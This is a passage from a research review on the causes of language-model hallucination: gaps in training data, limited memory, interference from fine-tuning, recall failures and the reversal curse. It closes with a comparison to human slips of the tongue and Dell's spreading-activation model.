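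In the proof, the facts that appear once in the training text serve only to estimate how many others are missing. The proof doesn't require the model to get those facts wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated procedure that memorises every fact in the text, including those that appear once, and picks dates at random for everybody else. Its error rate is also close to 20%, and all of its errors concern people who don't appear in the text.

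Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training very simple models, which choose each item from the previous one alone, on 10,000 film facts such as actor, director and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The gap between the two doesn't contradict the bound, because miscalibration also rose.

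They then deliberately miscalibrated a small language model by repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the final stage of its training on invented biographies. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40%. The repetition added no missing facts, but it made the model overconfident about some of the facts it had, so it produced those more often and invented less. This works when a model writes freely and can choose its own subject, but a model asked for a particular birthday has no such choice. The effect also depends on the model. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%.

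### What the bound leaves open

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable for a chatbot. Suppose the training text contains answers to 90% of questions and "I don't know" for the rest. A model that always responds "I don't know" never errs, but it is badly calibrated, with a δ of 0.9, so the bound drops to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers what it can with a database and a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and they attribute the persistence of hallucinations in chatbots largely to tests that reward guessing.

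Post-training changes a model's calibration and can also teach it to abstain. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. A blogger repeated the birthday test on newer models in the LessWrong post *paper close reading why language models hallucinate*. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, which presumably lacked the birthday, declined to guess. DeepSeek's default model, which presumably lacked it too, gave three wrong dates, but it said it didn't know when the prompt offered that option.

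Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that every possible model must hallucinate. One of their proofs lists all models and all inputs, then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first input, the second model is wrong on the second, and so on. Another uses the halting problem, the result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop running.

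These proofs show that no model can answer every conceivable question correctly, but not that every model must hallucinate. In the halting proof, the model must output 0 or 1 and cannot abstain. Mohsin and colleagues describe a refusal as incompleteness rather than hallucination. A model that abstains on the hard cases would be incomplete, as most people are, without stating anything false.

Das and Srivastava (2026) give a more serious reply in *Innovation*. They found that giving up calibration isn't enough for a model to avoid hallucinating. It also matters whether the model gives any probability to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. They assume that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If there are at most *K* true statements and |U| unseen ones, an unseen statement is true with a probability of at most *K*/|U|,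 so nearly everything new that the model produces is false.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. It holds for birthdays, where any date is as plausible as another, but a model that has learned to add can correctly state a sum it never saw. The blogger on LessWrong, discussing Kalai and colleagues, is similarly unsure that purely random facts are the reason for hallucinations. Many wrong answers concern facts that are neither random nor rare, such as the gas that hydrochloric acid gives off.

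### Facts that a model saw but stored badly

A fact can be in the training text and still not survive training. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate the two losses. Imagine *N* questions, each with *K* equally likely answers. A learner sees the answers to *M* of them and has *B* bits of memory. With *s* for *M/N*, the share of questions whose answers it saw, its error rate is at least

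$$s\,\delta^{\star}(B/M) + (1-s)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

The second part comes from guessing on questions that it never saw. The first comes from poor storage, and δ* (unrelated to the δ above) is the lowest possible error rate on seen facts when each gets *B/M* bits. With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per fact. Wang and colleagues calculated what happens with 5,000 questions and 160 bits:

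| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Error on seen facts | Error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

Overall accuracy improves slightly down the table, while memory for seen facts falls sharply. This result assumes that the learner spreads its memory over everything it sees. A better strategy might be to store a few facts well and ignore the rest. Still, real models show the general pattern. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on invented facts that linked random names to digits, errors on those facts rose as the number of facts grew, and giving the model more trainable weights delayed the rise.

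Limited memory explains why a model forgets facts, and *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) offers an explanation of why it also states falsehoods with confidence. In the paper's setup, the model is trained on every true statement and only has to distinguish these from false ones. Guo and Li prove that, with too little memory, the best way to minimise the usual training loss is to give every fact high confidence and some non-facts exactly the same confidence. Forgetting a few facts, or being slightly unsure about everything, would result in a higher loss.

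Recognising a fact takes less memory than ruling out everything that resembles it. If true statements are very rare and a model must accept all of them, it needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact to limit the fraction of false statements it accepts to ε. With ten bits per fact, it accepts about one false statement in 1,000, and halving that rate takes one more bit per fact. Guo and Li found the predicted errors in small models they trained on random strings and in larger ones they trained on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

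This is an important addition to Kalai and colleagues' argument because it produces confident errors even when the training text has no gaps. How much it explains depends on how much memory a large model has for such facts. Parameter counts don't tell us this, because arbitrary facts compete for space with grammar and other regularities that help more with prediction. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes related work in which changing the mixture of random facts and structured data abruptly shifted how memory was allocated.

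### Copied misconceptions

Real training text contains falsehoods, and a model can learn them just as it learns facts. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and leave it out of their proofs, so these errors are in addition to those their bound covers. Early evidence they cite includes TruthfulQA, a 2022 benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans that measures how models mimic human falsehoods.

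Calibration makes the copying of falsehoods worse. Suppose 70 of 100 training passages on a subject repeat a myth and 30 correct it. A well-calibrated base model will repeat the myth about 70% of the time at temperature 1, and greedy decoding will repeat it every time. The model may also have learned the truth, but it has correctly learned that people usually write the myth. Better recall of the training text wouldn't help, but post-training can. Kalai and colleagues note that it has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

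### Fine-tuning on new facts

Teaching a model true facts can also make it less accurate about others. Gekhman and others reported this effect in 2024, and Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. The researchers asked a small Qwen model each question under several prompts, and counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other known facts held back from training.

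At first the model learned only the format of the questions, and accuracy on the held-back facts peaked at 93%. As it began to learn the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Training on known facts alone caused no such drop, so the new facts caused the damage rather than fine-tuning itself.

There are at least three possible reasons. The model may have learned to answer whether or not it knows, it may have run out of room to store facts, or the new facts may have interfered with similar old ones. To tell these apart, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a made-up city in Greece, and about codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Learning facts about the realistic names made the model give wrong answers about real cities such as Milan, and these errors increased with the number of new facts. Learning facts about the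 codes barely increased errors, even with a million facts.

That result counts against the first two explanations, since a million coded facts should also have encouraged guessing and taken up space. It favours interference between similar names. The remedies also fit this explanation. When the researchers penalised the model for departing from an earlier version's answers, it still learned the new facts, and the loss on old ones shrank from about 15 points to about 2.

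Kaplan and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as forgetting, but the drop doesn't show whether training overwrote the old fact or only strengthened a competing answer. The weights may no longer encode that Milan is in Italy, or they may still encode it while the model assigns "Greece" a higher probability.

### Knowledge overshadowing

The same ambiguity arises in ordinary training when one association is much more common than another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, found that models mix up facts even when every sentence in the training text is true. A question often contains several conditions, and a model can answer based on the most common one and overlook the rest.

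*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) defines overshadowing using two groups of statements that share some words. Suppose a text states 100 times that the largest city in Australia is Sydney, and five times that the capital city is Canberra. The two groups share "city" and "Australia" but differ in "largest" and "capital". Overshadowing occurs when "capital" loses its influence and the model answers the question about the capital with "Sydney". Zhang and colleagues found that such errors become more frequent as the imbalance grows and as the description of the dominant condition gets longer.

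Zhang and colleagues interpret this as overgeneralisation, which suggests that the weights store a false rule, that questions about Australian cities have the answer Sydney, rather than that the model failed to recall a stored fact. But they also reduced hallucinations by 11.2% to 39.4% with a method that changes only the decoding, without further training. In the cases this corrected, the weights must have contained some information that favoured the right answer, because the method had no other source for it.

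Those cases look more like blocked recall. Most errors remained, and in these the model may never have learned the rarer fact properly. Both descriptions can also fit the same error, since a model can hold an overly broad rule and also know the exception but fail to apply it. The choice between calling that error false knowledge or failed recall then depends on whether some other question gets the model to answer "Canberra".

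### Why a wrong answer does not prove that a fact is missing

The arguments for missing knowledge concern error rates and don't identify the cause of any single error. Suppose a base model gets 30% of birthday questions wrong, and 20% of the birthday statements in its training text concern people who appear once. If users ask about people as often as the text mentions them, about 20 of the 30 percentage points come from people the model never saw. The other 10 could come from poor storage, interference or blocked recall, and a wrong date alone doesn't show what caused it.

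Repeating the question helps only a little in showing that a model lacks a fact, because Kaplan and colleagues would also have counted a stored fact as unknown if none of their prompts retrieved it. Checking the training text, even where outsiders can see it, doesn't settle whether the model stored the fact either, because training on a fact may not have been enough to store it.

Weakly stored knowledge can also be mistaken for a retrieval failure. Wang and colleagues asked about their invented facts in several ways, and as the number of facts grew, the model began to fail on rephrased questions before direct ones. This pattern can look like a failure to retrieve intact memories, but the more likely cause was that the model had too little memory for the number of facts and stored them just strongly enough to answer the easiest question.

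## The view that hallucinations are failures to recall stored facts

Calderon and colleagues argue that the strongest models now store nearly all the Wikipedia facts in their test, and that most of the remaining errors are failures to recall them. This is the boldest version of the recall view, and it is based on more than four million answers from 13 models about 2,150 facts. How far it holds depends on what counts as storing or recalling a fact.

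### Testing storage and recall separately

The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, selected them and wrote the questions, and the researchers used web search to discard questions with more than one answer. For one fact, about the Scottish band Love and Money, the passage gives the year and city in which the band formed, names three of its founders, and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson.

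In the storage test, the model sees this passage and has to name Paterson, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. In the knowledge test, the model answers four questions without seeing the passage. Two ask for the bassist, and two ask which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. In each pair, one question is worded much like the article and the other is worded as a user might type it.

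Calderon and colleagues asked these four questions with and without "thinking", their word for the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. They measured storage only without thinking, since a model that thinks might work out a fact that it doesn't hold. The results put each fact into one of five profiles:

- Encoding failure: the model fails the storage test and doesn't know the fact.
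- Recall failure: the model stores the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the model stores the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- Direct recall: the model stores the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Inference without encoding: the model fails the storage test but passes the four questions when it thinks. It may have worked out the answer, or the storage test may have missed the fact.

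The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
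| Gemma 3, 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro store 95% to 98% of the facts tested. Without thinking, they fail to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts tested despite storing them. Thinking reduces this to 11% to 12%. Gemini 3 Pro has nearly seven recall failures for every encoding failure.

In Google's Gemma models, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23% between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues' figures suggest that recall still improved with size, although they conclude that a larger size improves storage and doesn't necessarily improve recall. The smallest model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it stored (0.9 out of 14.3), and the largest about 47% (36.2 out of 76.4). Recall failures became more common because the larger model had many more stored facts that it could fail to recall.

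### How much of the gap comes from the test

The scoring counts a fact as stored if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly, and this difference creates a gap by itself. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any task, with or without the passage, and that the results are independent. It then passes at least one of the two storage tasks with probability $1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$, and all four questions with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. The gap is 33 points, about the size of GPT-5's, although the questions are no harder for this hypothetical model than the storage tasks.

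Results aren't independent, because two wordings of one question will usually succeed or fail together. The published figures allow a better estimate. Of the facts that GPT-5 stored, it passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reversed questions for 74%, but it passed all four for only about 65%. Someone who asked only the direct questions would therefore see it fail on about 17% of stored facts, not 35%. Requiring all four correct answers roughly doubles the gap, but a gap remains without that requirement. The requirement is a reasonable test of whether a model knows a fact robustly, but it overstates how often a single question gets a wrong answer.

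The passage could also help a model guess. Half the passages have at least 100 words, and the names and dates in them narrow down the possibilities. Calderon and colleagues instructed the model that selected the facts to avoid obvious answers, such as the country after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". The smallest Gemma model passed the storage test for only 14% of facts, so most answers can't be very easy to guess, although a larger model would guess better. Passages about events after a model's training would make a good control, since the model could only answer correctly by guessing or inferring. Another option is to give a much smaller hint, such as the first token of the answer, as *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) does.

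The choice of Wikipedia matters more for the general claim. Calderon and colleagues chose it because developers are likely to include it in training, so the low rate of missing facts is partly a result of that choice. Even the obscure facts in their set were notable enough for someone to write a page containing them. A test using facts like Kalai's birthday, or facts that appear only once in a training text, would give quite different proportions. The study is good evidence that recall limits strong models on encyclopedic facts, but it can't establish what share of all hallucinations are recall failures. Calderon and colleagues say that their findings may not carry over to other text.

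### Rare facts

Recall failures are more common for rare facts than for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a difference of 21 points.

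Earlier researchers mostly took errors on obscure facts as a sign that a model had not stored those facts. For the strongest models, these figures are evidence against that. But they don't show that the stored fact is intact, because a pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how strongly the model stored it. A model may recall a fact it saw only a few times in training when a whole passage leads up to it, but not otherwise. Wang and colleagues found something similar with their invented facts, where models failed rephrased questions before they failed direct ones.

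On that account, rewording the questions should have hurt performance here too, but Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in any of their 104 comparisons between article-like and natural wordings. This is some evidence against weak storage, but it isn't conclusive, because removing a 100-word passage is a far bigger change than swapping a few words. It also doesn't contradict the errors that Simhi and colleagues produced with an irrelevant introduction, since they changed the text around the question, not the question itself.

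### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They used invented celebrities so that the models could not have learned the answers elsewhere. Some celebrities always appeared with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always with the description first (*Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024). A model that has seen Barrington's name only before the description may fail when asked who directed the film.

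The reversal curse still affects strong models on real facts. GPT-5, for example, had a 9-point gap between direct and reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues interpret the curse as a recall failure. They reason that a model with no link from Bobby Paterson to Love and Money should struggle with that question in any format, but when the models were given four options, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four.

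This inference is weaker than it looks. A right choice suggests that the fact is somewhere in the weights, but it doesn't show that the model can recall the band from Paterson's name. A model that has learned only to go from the band to the bassist can start from each option, including "Love and Money", and check whether it leads to Paterson. It can also rule out Friends Again, another option, because the question already mentions it.

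A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, a failure called the reversal curse. Training experiments suggest that the model often never learned the link in that direction, rather than learning it and failing to retrieve it. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that reduce the curse by hiding parts of a text and having the model fill them in. The models answered reversed questions only if training had explicitly made them predict the entity being asked for, and they appeared to store the two directions separately rather than as one fact they could use both ways. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) also reports curing the curse by changing the training data.

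Some reversed questions are also inherently harder. The film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but so did other films, so a fair reversed question also needs the director's name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two ends of a statement doesn't always produce a valid reversal. Calderon and colleagues filtered out invalid reversals, but a festival is still a less distinctive starting point than a film title, which may account for some of the 9 points.

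### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think, thinking before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they stored but couldn't recall without thinking, compared with less than 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. It isn't obvious why thinking helps, since each question in this test needs only one fact. It helped most where recall without thinking was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

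In GPT-5 and most of the Gemini models, thinking can't have helped mainly by making answers more varied. More variety might let a model that is wrong eight times out of eight be right twice by luck, but it can't make a model right nearly every time. Calderon and colleagues looked at how consistently the models were right, and found that thinking made these models more likely both to get at least one answer in eight right and to be right nearly every time.

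When prompted to reason step by step, the larger Gemma models, which had no special training in thinking, got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently, as the dull explanation predicts. The benefit may therefore depend on training, although the model families also differ in other ways.

It is harder to rule out that models derive the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues point out that the questions don't require derivation and that thinking helps mainly with stored facts. But a model that has stored one fact about a band has probably stored others it could derive that fact from, so derivation should also work better for stored facts.

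Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked more closely at the mechanism. They used three models in which thinking can be switched on and off without changing the weights. One of their measures is the chance that at least one of up to 100 answers is right, and thinking raised it in every case, sometimes nearly doubling it. But a model can do well on this measure by guessing. If the right answer has only a 1% chance on each attempt, it has a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. Their controlled experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also report the accuracy of single answers, are more informative.

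One experiment replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, another set. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the length itself matters, presumably because the model does more computation as it processes the extra tokens. On SimpleQA-Verified the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank, and the repeated sentence never worked as well as real thinking.

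The content of the model's thinking matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining list with thinking switched off. The list helped more than filler of the same length. They call this effect factual priming, after the way thinking of one concept makes it easier for people to recall related ones.

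Gekhman and colleagues give the example of asking a model who was the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, the model named Jitari Malla. With filler it named the seventh king, and with a list of the first nine it correctly named Birendra. This is a less clean test of recall than it seems, because a list of nine kings turns the question into "who comes next?", much as Calderon's passages do. They also noticed that models often list candidate answers while thinking. A model could therefore answer a reversed question without any reverse link, by naming several bands and checking who played bass in each.

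The facts a model produces while thinking can prime it to recall the right answer, but false ones can mislead it. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, but only 26.4% were right when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question, and found a smaller effect. In a simulation that kept only attempts whose facts had passed a web search, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3%.

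Further training may improve recall as well. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't by default reason as well as they can on factual questions, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, can improve their reasoning. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), the same kind of training can make a model give right answers reliably and directly without adding new facts, but only if the model already gives those answers occasionally.

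### The steps of recall inside a model

These experiments infer recall from answers alone. Researchers have also traced it inside smaller models whose weights they can inspect. A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, processes text in layers and keeps a list of numbers, called a representation, for each token. Each layer updates it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

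Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the representation of token *i* after layer ℓ. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and GPT-J on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which both leads to a single answer, "Apple", and names its subject clearly. They found three steps:

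1. Early MLPs enrich the subject. By its last token, the representation of "Iron Man" contains information related to "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Switching off early MLPs in GPT-2 removed about 88% of such related words.
2. The relation, here "is owned by", passes to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's representation.

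When the researchers blocked the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Just before the extraction step, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words scored from the subject's representation, and attention then moved it to the top. This pattern appeared in 68.2% of GPT-2's answers, so it is the usual mechanism but not the only one. The study covered only questions that the models answered correctly.

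In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied the same account to errors. They converted the MLP outputs for the subject into scores for every word in the vocabulary. If the right answer did not reach the top 1% in any layer, they called the error an enrichment failure. If it did, they called the error an extraction failure, meaning that the model had retrieved the answer but not selected it. Extraction failures made up 78% of the errors in Llama-2 and 70% in Pythia, but only 33% in GPT-J.

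For two of the three models, this seems to support the recall view, but the threshold is lenient. In Llama-2, the top 1% is 320 tokens, and reaching it at one layer is enough. A question about which country a city is in might pass because the model ranks many countries highly at that layer. An enrichment failure doesn't prove that the fact is missing either, since the early layers may store it without retrieving it. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that reading representations as words is approximate, especially in early layers.

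Yu and colleagues' experiment with random noise is more persuasive. They added strong noise to the subject's representation before the first layer, with three times the spread of the normal input values, and checked whether the model now preferred the right answer. It did so about 55% of the time in extraction failures and 14% in enrichment failures, which suggests that the model was closer to preferring the right answer in extraction failures. The subject also tended to have a strong association with the wrong answer, as Australia does with Sydney. The model's uncertainty did little to distinguish the two kinds of failure. Yu and colleagues describe models as less certain in enrichment failures, but the averages they report show slightly more certainty in those cases.

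Newer work suggests that recall errors don't always come from one broken step in a single sequence. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that the layers that process the subject are redundant, so damage to one of them needn't cause an error. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) found that in two small Gemma 2 models, the systems relevant to retrieval failed to work together on ordinary factual questions. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, retrieval worked but the models had too little control over misleading associations. Some errors that look like stored falsehoods may therefore be failures to suppress a familiar wrong answer.

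### Facts that a model can recite but not use

A model can also store a fact in a form that no question can retrieve. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with 100,000 invented people, each with a six-sentence biography giving details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained small models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half.

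The models had memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. Yet a model trained on one biography per person answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the person's name, getting 33% right. Larger models and more than a thousand passes through the text made little difference.

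Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each biography appeared in five versions with different wording and sentence order. Rewording alone brought it to 41%, and shuffling the sentences without rewording them brought it to 70%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small classifiers called probes to read the details from the model's representations. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time before the text reached the word just before the employer's name, and nearly 100% of the time at that word. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text rather than to the person. When the model had been trained on varied biographies, the probe could read almost every detail as soon as the person's name had appeared.

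This matters for Calderon's storage test, which supplies the preceding text, so a model could pass with a fact it can only recite. Calderon and colleagues expect that fixing recall failures will require changes after pretraining, but fine-tuning couldn't fix recall of these facts. Varying the pretraining text worked, as did mixing in questions about some of the people, which raised accuracy on the others to 86.6% even with one biography per person.

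Real training text makes recall easier, since the web repeats popular facts in many wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies of some people improved answers about others who had only one. But obscure facts appear in fewer wordings, which could explain why strong models store them and then fail to recall them. In GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, thinking recovers around 60% of the facts that direct recall misses, so the models must be able to reach those facts from the question. Some of the remaining facts may be ones the models can only recite as part of the original passage. More thinking or a better prompt would help with these only if it led the models to reproduce that passage.

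## What slips of the tongue show about noise

People also fail to produce words they know, most clearly in slips of the tongue. Speakers often correct themselves a moment later, so they must have known the right word. Slips are the nearest human equivalent of a selection error, and psychologists have detailed theories of where the noise that causes them arises.

### What collected slips look like

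In *SPACER*, Upadhye, Li and Futrell (2025) extracted 576 utterances from recorded conversations in which a speaker said one word and replaced it with another. One speaker, describing retired people who dislike the heat of Florida but also "the heat of the northeast", changed the second "heat" to "cold". Another said people were "standing" around and changed it to "sitting". Some of these repairs may not fix slips. A speaker who changes "east coast" to "northeast coast" may only want to be more precise.

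Long before such databases existed, the linguist Victoria Fromkin (1971) and the psychologist Merrill Garrett (1975) used collections of slips to work out how people build sentences. Besides substituting one word for another, speakers swap words and sounds. In *Incremental Lexical Learning in Speech Production*, Oppenheim (2011) illustrates a word swap with the sentence "The dog chased a squirrel". A speaker is more likely to say "The squirrel chased a dog", which swaps two nouns, than "The chased dog a squirrel", which swaps a noun and a verb.

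Garrett noticed that exchanged sounds usually come from neighbouring words, whatever their grammatical category, while exchanged words usually share a category and can be further apart. This difference suggests that speakers first put words into grammatical positions and fill in the sounds later, since both kinds of exchange should follow the same rules if speakers arranged words and sounds in a single step. In one of Fromkin's examples, a speaker who meant "an eating marathon" said "a meeting arathon". The speaker said "a" to fit "meeting", so they must have settled the form of the article after the "m" had moved.

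### How Dell's model produces a slip

In 1986, the psychologist Gary Dell proposed that slips arise as activation spreads through a network of meanings, words and sounds. *Lexical Access in Aphasic and Nonaphasic Speakers* (Dell, Schwartz and colleagues, 1997) applied this theory to picture naming in healthy speakers and in people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, often a stroke. *Interactivity and Continuity in Normal and Aphasic Language Production* (Ruml, Caramazza and colleagues, 2003) describes the picture-naming simulation in detail.

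The network has three layers. The top layer holds features of meaning, the middle layer holds words, and the bottom layer holds sounds. Each word connects to ten features, and words with related meanings, such as "cat" and "dog", share three of them. To name a picture of a cat, the program goes through five steps:

1. It activates the ten features of "cat".
2. Activation spreads through the network for eight time steps.
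3. The program selects the most active word and gives it an extra boost.
4. Activation spreads for another eight time steps.
5. The program outputs the most active first consonant, vowel and final consonant.

At each time step, every node keeps part of its activation, receives more from its neighbours, and gets some random noise. In simplified form, the activation of node *j* is

$$A_j(t) = (1-q)\,A_j(t-1) + w\sum_i A_i(t-1) + \text{noise}$$

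where *q* is the rate of decay, *w* is the strength of the connections, and the sum runs over the nodes connected to *j*. Usually "cat" wins in step 3, since all ten of its features are active. Sometimes noise lifts "dog" above it. Noise can also spoil step 5 after the right word has won, which may produce the nonword "dat".

The connections run in both directions, so sounds send activation back up to words before the program selects one. This feedback can explain two patterns in slips. Bernard Baars, Michael Motley and Donald MacKay demonstrated the first in 1975 by inducing slips in the laboratory. Participants silently read several word pairs with the same order of initial sounds, then said aloud a pair with the opposite order. They turned "darn bore" into "barn door" more often than they turned "dart board" into "bart doard". Psychologists call this preference for real words lexical bias.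 In Dell's network, "barn" and "door" have word nodes that reinforce their sounds, while "doard" has none. Baars and colleagues instead preferred the explanation that speakers check their planned speech and catch nonwords more easily.

The second pattern is that mixed errors, which resemble the intended word in both meaning and sound, such as "rat" for "cat", are more common than chance would predict. Ruml and colleagues recount that Dell and Reich found this in 1981 by looking at how often words said in error that were related in meaning to the intended word also sounded like it. In the network, "rat" gets activation from the meaning it shares with "cat" and, through feedback, from the sounds they share.

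Feedback fits both patterns, but the naming errors of people with aphasia don't settle whether it exists. Ruml and colleagues tested several versions of the model on 50 Italian patients, and a version without feedback fitted the data as well as the one with it. *An evaluation of a computational model of lexical access*, a reply to the 1997 paper, also concluded that the original model fitted that paper's patients poorly.

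### Noise and stored structure

Slips are not random, even if noise causes them. Dell and colleagues estimated how often a random but pronounceable string of English sounds would fall into each type of error. The table compares their estimates with the errors of 278 people with aphasia, calculated from averages in Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*. It leaves out cases where the person gave no name, which were 22% of all responses.

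| Type of error | Example for "cat" | Random sounds | People with aphasia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonword | dat | 80% | 26% |
| Unrelated word | log | 10% | 20% |
| Similar sound only | hat | 9% | 38% |
| Related meaning only | dog | 1% | 14% |
| Both | rat | 0.4% | 3% |

Even after brain damage, people's errors are far from random. About three quarters are real words, and errors related in meaning to the right word are more than ten times as common as in random output. The healthy speakers in the 1997 study named about 97% of the pictures correctly, and most of their errors were also related in meaning.

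Roughly, noise determines when a slip of the tongue occurs, and the connections the speaker has built up in memory determine which wrong word comes out. Noise can explain why somebody calls a cat a dog today and not tomorrow, but not why "dog" comes out so much more often than "fog".

*Back to the Future* (Upadhye and Futrell, 2025) found that speakers were more likely to say a word by mistake if the preceding words made it predictable, and less likely if the upcoming words did. Speakers apparently have some of the rest of the sentence in mind, which makes them less likely to say words that fit only what they have already said. A language model computes each token's probability from the preceding text alone, although its internal activity may reflect what is likely to come later.

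### Slips that come from learning

Errors can become more common even if the amount of noise stays the same. When people name a series of pictures, each animal they name makes the next animal harder to name, an effect called cumulative semantic interference. After naming a goat, they are slower to name a horse, no matter how many unrelated pictures, such as cars or tomatoes, they name in between.

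Oppenheim describes experiments by Schnur and colleagues in which people repeatedly named a small set of pictures. Healthy speakers were slower and made more errors when all the pictures came from one category. For people with aphasia, the extra semantic errors and omissions in these sets grew with each round, while other errors, such as errors of sound, showed the opposite pattern. Lengthening the pause between pictures from one second to five didn't weaken the effect. This counts against leftover activation as the cause, since activation should fade within a second or two.

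Oppenheim, Dell and Schwartz (2010), in work that forms the first five chapters of Oppenheim's dissertation, attribute the effect to learning. In their model, features of meaning activate words, with some noise, and a control process amplifies all the words until one has a clear lead. The wrong word may take the lead, or the process may run out of time and produce no word. After each attempt, the connection from feature *j* to word *i* changes by

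$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, a_i(1-a_i)(d_i-a_i)\,a_j$$

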